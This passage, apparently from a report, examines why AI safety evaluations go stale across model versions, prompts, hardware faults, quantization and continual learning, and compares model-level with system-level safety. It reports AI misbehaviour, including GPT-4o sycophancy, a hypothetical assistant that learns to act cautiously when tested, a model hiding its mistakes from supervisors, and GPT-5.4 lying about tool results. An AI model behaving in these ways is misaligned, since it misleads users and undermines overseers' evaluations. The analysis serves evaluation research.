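Even a test with the right safeguards in place applies only to the version the testers had. The company may serve users a different checkpoint under the same name, change the system prompt, run the weights on different hardware or in a compressed form, or give users different settings. There are documented cases of each, mostly in the companies' own accounts.

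### The Llama 4 that came second

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second. The standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, added it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

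LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's replies were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality people saw elsewhere on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. That may be true of some services, but the two leaderboard entries were different models.

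The thirty-place gap overstates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. The Decoder points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list.

A company can also gain from luck if it enters many variants and publishes only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available through the public API.

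Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it published results only for publicly available models. The Llama 4 entry is hard to reconcile with that last claim.

Arena's rules are now stricter. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that enters a model shortly before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. Arena also marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release, which should remove most of the benefit of a lucky variant. But the company can still choose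 the system prompt for its entry, so a programmer who calls the same model without that prompt may get different replies.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

ChatGPT users had several versions of GPT-4o within one week of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT that week could therefore have been testing the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a revised prompt.

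Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, whether malicious users could do harm with it, and how it answered questions about suicide and health. Staff also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

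In this case OpenAI had tested the version it released, but not specifically for sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing each change separately could miss. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems of this kind block a release.

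OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outside researcher who had measured GPT-4o's flattery in March would have had no warning that the result was out of date.

Outsiders also had trouble working out what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden prompt before and after the rollback, and to have found changes that could explain the flattery. Even if the extracted text was accurate, this comparison can't show that the prompt caused the flattery, because OpenAI replaced the weights at about the same time. OpenAI attributes the flattery to the training.

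### Grok's instructions

The clearest cases of a changed system prompt come from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, and the company began publishing Grok's prompts online.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software around the bot. The update was active for 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok imitated extremist posts. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

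If xAI's account is right, a test of Grok through the API would probably have found nothing wrong on either day. Even a weekly test of the bot itself could have missed a fault that lasted 16 hours. Publishing the prompts helps researchers compare test dates with the dates of prompt changes, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Published prompts also don't show whether the model has changed, which is the other possible cause of the jump in Grok's pseudo-science scores described earlier.

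### Faults in the servers

A model with the same weights and prompt can give worse answers if the machines running it have a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users sent to the wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some people got many more bad answers than others. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

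The second fault sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so an English reply might contain a Thai greeting. The third sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the third fault until Anthropic removed that fix, believing it had solved the underlying problem. The fault also depended on conditions unrelated to the question, including how many requests the hardware was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

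In its early weeks, the first fault would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Of 1,000 questions, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by 0.8 points, less than the usual sampling error for a test of that size. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

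Failure rates also depended on how people accessed the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. A researcher using Bedrock and a customer using Anthropic's own API could have used a model with the same name on the same day and had quite different failure rates.

Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Researchers can check past results against its public record of incidents. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, so anyone who recorded when they tested Claude can see that some results from the previous six weeks may be unreliable.

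### Storing weights with fewer bits

Companies can also change how they store the weights to save money. Developers usually train a model with 16 bits for each weight, which allows 65,536 different values. *Quantization*, the usual form of compression, rounds each weight to the nearest value on a much shorter list. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these are spaced 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Removing another bit roughly doubles the spacing and therefore the largest possible rounding error.

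Compression reduces the memory a model needs. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 9 gigabytes at 2.8 bits. When Meta announced Llama 4, it advertised that the smaller model, Scout, fits on a single H100 chip, and noted in brackets that this requires four-bit compression. Anyone who runs Scout this way is using a compressed version, but the test results they read may have come from the uncompressed one.

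*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether compression makes models more biased. The main experiment used several versions of the Qwen3.6-27B model, from 16 bits per weight down to about one. Compression made almost no difference on the standard safety tests. Every compressed version refused about 98% of harmful requests and scored about 97% on ambiguous questions from the BBQ bias test.

Ferrara then asked open-ended questions in eight languages that gave the model room to bring up a stereotype. In one question, a user planning a workshop in Lisbon and Havana asked whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. Two language models judged the replies, one from the same Qwen family as the model under test and the other Claude Sonnet 5. Ferrara also ran a second open-ended test, CEB, with different questions. The table gives the share of replies each judge marked as biased.

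| Test | Judge | "4-bit" version | "2-bit" version | "1-bit" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Same family | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Main test | Independent | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| CEB | Same family | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| CEB | Independent | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

A model that passes the usual tests can therefore still produce stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. But this may have little to do with compression. On the main test, the independent judge's figures hardly change from one version to the next. They start at four bits, though, so they don't show whether the uncompressed model does any better. *StereoTales* (2026), which tested 23 models in ten languages, also warns that models with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice bias tests may still show bias when they write freely. The problem would then lie in the test rather than in differences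 between versions.

The evidence that compression itself adds bias comes mainly from CEB. Both judges found more bias in the two-bit version than in the four-bit one. The independent judge's figure rose from 13.5% to 23.0%, and with about 960 replies per version, that increase is too large to be chance. The one-bit figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a separately built model. Ferrara also compared five model families and could not establish an increase in any of them. He calls the effect of compression provisional, which fits these results, although the paper's abstract calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of compression.

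Ferrara's explanation for why refusals survive compression starts with the margin *m* by which a model prefers a harmless continuation over another. Suppose rounding shifts this margin by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. The chance that rounding reverses the choice is then Φ(−*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *m* and *σ* are both 0.5, the chance is 16%. Removing one bit doubles *σ* and raises the chance to 31%. With a margin of 4, the chance is only 0.003% even after removing the bit. The margins for refusing dangerous requests are presumably wide because models are directly trained to refuse them. Models are trained less thoroughly to avoid generalisations, such as those about people in Havana.

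This explanation is plausible, but it predicts that stereotypes increase as precision falls, which the independent judge did not find on the main test. Ferrara offers it as an account of the mechanism, not as a proof.

A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Ferrara cites work by Rath and Maliakkal in which three-bit compression turned between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers into stereotypical ones. Hua and colleagues found that such changes often cancel out in the overall score while particular groups fare much better or worse. The effect may also depend on language. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, English scores changed less than those in other languages on a question-answering test of bias and on harmful instructions, but more on a test of the model's underlying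 word preferences.

Ferrara (2026), in the Tech Policy Press article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that safety reports should state the precision of the version tested. The model's label is not enough, since the "2-bit" version of Qwen uses 2.8 bits per weight on average because its makers kept some parts at higher precision. According to the study's measurements, labels overstate compression by 11% to 40%. The article mistakenly claims that they understate it by a factor of three to 14, but those figures match how much smaller the compressed versions are than the original.

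### Recognising a model by its replies

A customer can't inspect the weights behind an API, but can test whether the replies come from the expected model. A single odd reply is weak evidence, but each model has its own pattern of choices, which shows up over many replies.

Suppose a tester asks for a random number between one and ten. The published model, run on the tester's own computer, answers "seven" in 120 of 200 attempts. A hosting company's endpoint, with the same settings, answers "seven" in 90 of 200. If both were the same model, a gap this large would occur only about three times in 1,000, so the endpoint is probably serving something other than the published model.

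For longer replies, the tester needs a measure of similarity between two texts, such as how many characters match at the same positions. Call the average similarity within the first set of replies *s*(A,A), within the second set *s*(B,B), and between the sets *s*(A,B). The distance between the two sources is then

*D* = *s*(A,A) + *s*(B,B) − 2*s*(A,B)

If both sets come from the same model, replies should be about as similar across the sets as within them, and *D* will be close to zero. To see whether a given value could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two new sets and calculates *D* again, perhaps 1,000 times. If only five of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the probability of getting such a value when both sets come from the same model is about 0.5%.

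In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind to compare 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the endpoints gave a different pattern of replies. The method can detect a difference, but it can't show whether the cause is compression, a hidden prompt or another model, or whether the replies are any worse. It would probably also miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, since 200 replies would include only one or two bad ones.

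A closed model's weights are not published, so outsiders can only compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that does this automatically. At regular intervals, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records what they refuse. It detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material related to Israel, and early the next month GPT-5 began to refuse material about medication abortion.

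Dai and colleagues mention political events that coincided with these changes, but the timing alone can't show that the events caused the changes. The collection also has only about 60 texts per category (3,121 texts in 52 categories), so two extra refusals raise a category's rate by about three percentage points. The system is most useful for flagging where researchers should look more closely.

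### Different answers for different people

Two people may get different behaviour even when the company has changed nothing. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) that answers could differ markedly between two users' sessions, as well as between a user's session and a *stateless* request, which carries no history.

Some of that variation is ordinary randomness. The rest matters most if it is uneven across users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 2% of conversations on average. The rate could be 2% for everyone, or 1% for most people and 21% for one user in 20. A stateless test, which doesn't include users' chat histories, can't distinguish these cases, and the users at higher risk may be those whose histories are full of distress.

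There is a hint of this pattern in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. Company experiments also create differences between users. For example, people in OpenAI's A/B test received the new GPT-4o before everyone else. A product test with one fresh account therefore can't support a claim about users in general, which requires testing a range of accounts.

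### Systems that keep learning

So far, the weights have changed only when a company replaced them. A memory feature adds text to the model's input without changing the weights. In *continual learning*, the weights change while people are using the system.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented programming assistant called CodeBot, which learns from the suggestions that users accept or reject. Before its release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Some security professionals with a legitimate need then object to its refusals, and are more satisfied when it helps. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns to give in more often. After six months, it may help people it would have refused at first, although nobody attacked it or decided to change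 it.

CodeBot could also learn what a safety test looks like and behave more cautiously during one. Testing it more often might make this worse, because each test gives it another example to learn from.

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. But the GPT-4o update was a slower version of the same process. Users rewarded agreeable answers, OpenAI trained on their ratings, and the next version was more agreeable. Because the update was a separate version, OpenAI could test it before release and withdraw it afterwards. If the system had learned continuously, OpenAI would have needed saved checkpoints to return to an earlier version.

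One proposed solution is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far the system may change from the version that passed the tests before someone has to test it again. It makes more sense to measure this drift by the system's behaviour on a fixed set of questions it never learns from than by the size of the change in its weights. Compression alters nearly every weight and can leave refusals as they were, while a small change in the right place might remove them. Other proposals are to keep a log of what the system has learned, or to separate the parts that learn from the parts that control safety. The initiative considers none of these proposals fully developed.

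### How long a result stays valid

A test result stops being valid when something that affects the answers changes, so how long it is likely to stay valid depends on how much the company can change without telling anyone. The periods in the table are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Version tested | What can change without notice | How long to rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the tester's own computer | Nothing, if the tester keeps the same file, software and settings | Indefinitely, for that version |
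| API name with a date | Filters, hardware and server faults | Perhaps months, with occasional rechecks |
| API name without a date | All of these, and the weights | Weeks; one such endpoint went from mostly harmful to mostly protective behaviour within two months |
| Chat app | All of these, and the prompt, the choice of model, memory and experiments on users | Days, unless someone rechecks it |

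A comparison between two models can outlast the exact scores, and so can a finding that a certain kind of failure is possible. An old result may also remain accurate for years by luck. The trouble is that nobody can know this without testing again, and they can only do that properly if the first report recorded enough. Many academic papers omit even the date. A useful report would include:

- the full model name, and for open weights the exact file and its measured bits per weight
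- the company and platform that ran the model
- the system prompt, tools, filters and reasoning settings, with a note of any that the tester could not see
- the date and time of every request
- for an app, the country, the subscription plan, and whether memory was on and what it contained
- the number of repeated runs, and all the questions and replies

Authors are most likely to leave out the model's replies, which a later researcher could use to check for a change without repeating the whole study. If a model once got 90% of 200 questions right, asking the same 200 again gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 80%. Comparing the wording of the old and new replies may reveal a different model even when the score is the same. If some questions are dangerous, the tester can share the full record privately with other researchers and publish only the safe parts.

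## Is safety a property of the model, the product or the way it is used?

A careful test record can show how one version of a model answered a set of questions on a given date, but it is harder to tell from those answers whether the model is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge it from the model alone.

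### The argument from missing context

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email telling a colleague that a deadline has moved and asking her to open the attached schedule. The same email is ordinary office work if the attachment is a schedule, but phishing if the attachment is malware and the sender is a thief.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that harm depends on context, here the attachment and the sender's purpose. Their second is that the model often lacks this context. The thief needs only the text and can add the attachment later, so has no reason to mention it. If the thief and the office worker send the same request, the model can't treat them differently except by chance, and training can't change that. A test of how often the model refuses such requests is therefore a poor measure of how much fraud it would prevent.

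They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can check a link or attachment, whoever wrote the message. A company can also review an account's history, because several hundred requests together may reveal a purpose that no single request does.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking, and they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The first version of their essay also made an exception for intimate images of people who haven't consented. A reader pointed out that consent, too, is context the model lacks. They accepted the correction but added that many developers sensibly refuse to produce any intimate images, whereas refusing to write any emails would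 be absurd.

This correction shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. A model that can't separate good requests from bad ones can still follow a sensible rule for all of them. Suppose a share *q* of some kind of request comes from wrongdoers, helping one of them causes extra harm *H*, and refusing a legitimate user costs *c*. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*c*

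If one request in 1,000 is malicious, *H* has to be more than 999 times *c*. An email probably fails this test, because a thief can easily write one without help. Detailed instructions for spreading a disease could pass it. The case for a safeguard in the model therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the information the model has about the user.

### O'Keefe's reply

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. He wrote that choosing the best level for a measure takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one level or the other don't help.

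The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and say that aligning models is not useless. The two sides also answer partly different questions, one about whether we can judge safety by looking at the model and the other about whether changing the model can reduce harm. A device that limits a car's top speed can save lives, even though nobody can tell from the engine how dangerously its owner will drive. O'Keefe could therefore be right about where to put safeguards even if the missing-context argument is sound. But his reply doesn't give a rule for choosing the level, and the right level differs from one danger to another.

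### A fraudulent email

The email is the example that best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Training can teach a model to refuse a request that states a fraudulent purpose, but a thief will soon learn to leave the purpose out.

How much context the model lacks depends partly on the product. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes an agentic system as a model, a harness and an environment, and treats safety as a property of all three together. If an office assistant attaches the file and sends the email itself, its maker can have it inspect the file first. This check would stop a careless thief, but a careful one would ask the assistant only for the text and send the email from another program. The email scanner might still catch the attachment.

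### Dangerous technical knowledge

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts for a terrorist were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask a model would be about general biology, so the model could be sure of not helping only if it refused all bioengineering questions.

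The first part of this argument is weaker than it was. GPT-6 Astra, as reported earlier, scored above OpenAI's warning level on questions about laboratory procedures, so models may now help with some practical steps that once seemed too hard for them. The second part still holds, because a student and a terrorist can ask the same question about why a cell culture died.

A model can nevertheless reduce the danger without knowing who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from training models to comply or refuse according to the user's intent. That method works poorly when users hide their intent, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may help an attacker. The newer training focuses on whether the output is safe. This suits questions about pathogens,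 where the danger grows with the detail, but it doesn't help with the phishing email, whose full text is harmless by itself.

Withholding risky answers hurts legitimate researchers who need the details. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving such answers only to verified users, so that the product would supply some of the context the model lacks. Anthropic similarly gives verified organisations separate access to Mythos. Verification can show that someone works at a laboratory, but not what they intend to do with an answer.

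These measures also fail in different ways. Stolen weights come without the company's filters, and a model trained without dangerous material might still work out some of it by combining harmless facts. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, recommends combining limits on the training data, the weights and the running system, because each has its own weaknesses when used alone. For this case, O'Keefe's mixed approach is more convincing than relying mainly on defences outside the model. Testing the model without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend, is also useful here, because its ability to explain a dangerous procedure doesn't depend on who asks.

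### Unwanted goals across many settings

Suppose a model tends to hide its mistakes from its supervisors, whether it is deployed as a programming assistant, an office agent or a customer-service chatbot. The missing-context argument has little force here, because no user is concealing anything from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they say that the argument applies less strongly outside misuse.

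We can reasonably call this tendency a property of the model, even though it appears only in particular circumstances. Glass is brittle even in a cupboard, and we learn this by seeing what happens when pieces of it fall. Similarly, a tester can put one model into many settings and look for behaviour that recurs. If the tester finds any, the developer can correct it once for every product built on the model.

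The product still determines how much damage the tendency can do. A chatbot that hides a mistake may leave a customer with a wrong answer, while an agent with access to a company's accounts may hide a missing payment. The tester also has to choose the settings, including the scaffold, which can change a model's results considerably. The claim that a model hides its mistakes therefore means that it did so across a stated range of settings. Showing that it never does so would require evidence about untested settings.

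### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers have dealt with a similar division between parts and finished systems for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the term *upstream* safety for work on an AI model's general abilities and behaviour, including benchmarks and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave. *Downstream* safety is the traditional kind, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it.

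A downstream analysis starts with a *hazard*, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers then look for possible causes, such as a sticking valve, a software fault or a nurse's mistake. In a *fault tree*, they start from the hazard and work out which combinations of failures could produce it. They also take each part that could fail and trace the effects. They try to make sure that no single failure can cause the hazard, for instance by adding a second, different sensor. They may then write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment.

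The same machine can need a different safety analysis in a different environment. McDermid and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot in a care home, where it has to limit its force around frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk may be maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. A test showing that the robot can lift 40 kilograms is useful in both places, but it doesn't establish whether the robot is safe in either.

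This method also covers harm from a system that works as intended. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still harm someone who needed an ambulance but spent 20 minutes typing instead of calling one.

In the example of the parent asking about ibuprofen, the downstream method would start from a child receiving a harmful dose. Engineers use guide words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to find ways a system could depart from its purpose. The chatbot could leave out a warning about the child's kidney problem, give a dose when it should send the parent to a doctor, state too high a dose, or give the dose for another medicine. The parent could also enter the wrong weight or misread a correct answer. A benchmark of medical knowledge covers only some of these causes.

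Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric car motor, because a manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or use one or two for the rear wheels only, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses. McDermid and colleagues conclude that AI needs safety work both upstream, on the model, and downstream, on each product. They suggest that upstream tests could produce a list of ways models go wrong, which downstream engineers would then check for in each product.

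Upstream results also matter to product makers because, if the same model writes answers and checks them, one weakness may cause both steps to fail. McDermid and colleagues make this point about proposals to use one AI system to vouch for another, and warn that even separate models may share limitations if they were trained on the same data.

Traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, while tests of AI models have found jailbreaks that succeed in tens of per cent of attempts. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak lets someone do. It would matter little in a chatbot that recommends films but a great deal in one that controls a syringe pump.

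Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the term "AI safety" because it implies that AI is a system when it is only a component. "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are," he wrote, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). This is good advice for product makers, but work on the model itself is still needed because builders can't design protections against a component's failures without knowing how it fails.

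### The Oxford trial

Even when a product is complete, the person using it may misunderstand a good answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as one about a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

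The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

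| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

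On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used them chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

In the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was mentioned fell by about 26 points when a participant, rather than the researchers, described the problem. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

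The transcripts help explain the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that 16 participants first gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of the 16 supplied more later. The models made mistakes as well. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

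As for the second loss, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at leaving out wrong suggestions. Some of the gap in identifying conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. A model that names five conditions has more chances of a match than a person who names one. The gap in choosing care doesn't have this problem. It is much smaller, at about 12 points, and was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

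Neither a medical exam nor simulated patients predicted these results well. The models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

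This is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach the person using it, but it isn't a test of a consumer product. The participants used a plain chat window built for the study, which sent their messages to the models through APIs. A real app might remember a patient's history or have instructions to ask more questions, either of which could reduce the first loss. To reduce the second loss, the app would also have to make the important part of its advice easy to recognise. The participants also weren't ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms better or worse than they did.

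The trial took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may do better, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better medical scores will help real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did best of three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency or made other major safety errors.

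Narayanan and Kapoor excluded overreliance on medical advice from the missing-context argument and wrote that studying models makes sense for understanding such harm. The trial partly supports this. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in almost half of cases, which a test of the model could reveal, but such a test would have missed most of the failure to identify conditions.

### Which claims need which evidence

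The right level to test depends on what someone wants to claim. For the parent with the ibuprofen question, claims that sound alike can need quite different evidence:

| Claim | What has to be tested |
|---|---|
| The model can state the right dose for a child who weighs 20 kilograms | The model |
| With its refusals removed, the model can explain how to make a dangerous drug | The model, without safeguards |
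| The model tends to agree with parents who insist on a higher dose | The model, in many settings |
| The app warns a parent whose saved history mentions the child's kidney problem | The product, with its memory |
| The app's filters stop requests for the dangerous drug | The product, against people trying to get past them |
| Parents who use the app give the right dose more often than parents who read the packet | Parents using the product |

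Tests of the model can support claims about its knowledge, its abilities, content that is harmful in itself, and tendencies that recur across settings. Claims about permissions, filters and memory require tests of the product, because the model doesn't contain them. Claims that people will make better decisions or come to less harm require tests that include people. Researchers can run such tests even in ordinary medical practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned groups of clinicians to work with or without a language-model assistant, and analysed 9,347 visits by real patients.

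## How can a deployed product be tested?

A company can partly test a product before release by having the new model respond to conversations people had with the current version. After release, outsiders can question the product through its website, and researchers can study the people who use it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI published a method for this, called *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

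1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed names and other identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, using software that resembles the product's.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, then have another model count each known kind according to fixed instructions.
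5. After release, count the same failures in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a parent asked ChatGPT about a fever, then about ibuprofen, and then mentioned the child's kidney problem. The simulation keeps all three messages and the old model's first two answers, and the new model writes only the third answer. This tests the new model in a realistic situation that no tester had to invent. But the simulation can't show how the parent would have responded to the new answer, or how the conversation would have gone over 20 turns with the new model. In OpenAI's early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

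The team used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four GPT-5 reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. Only a company that has its users' conversations can run the test in this form.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table compares forecasts for six kinds of failure in GPT-5.4 with the rates OpenAI measured after release, per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

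| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast was closer than a guess of no change for the first three, but the guess was closer for the last three. Over all 20 kinds, the forecast was closer for 11 and was no better than the guess on average.

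Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some failures are always far more common than others, so anyone who knew the old rates could predict much of the pattern.

The method did better when behaviour changed a lot. Among failures whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of 13. Without that cut-off, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. A developer deciding on a release can't apply the cut-off, because nobody yet knows which rates will change that much.

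Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not clearly beat either alternative. They then made the simulation more realistic and froze the new forecasts shown in the table on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team also corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with, and both corrections made the method look worse.

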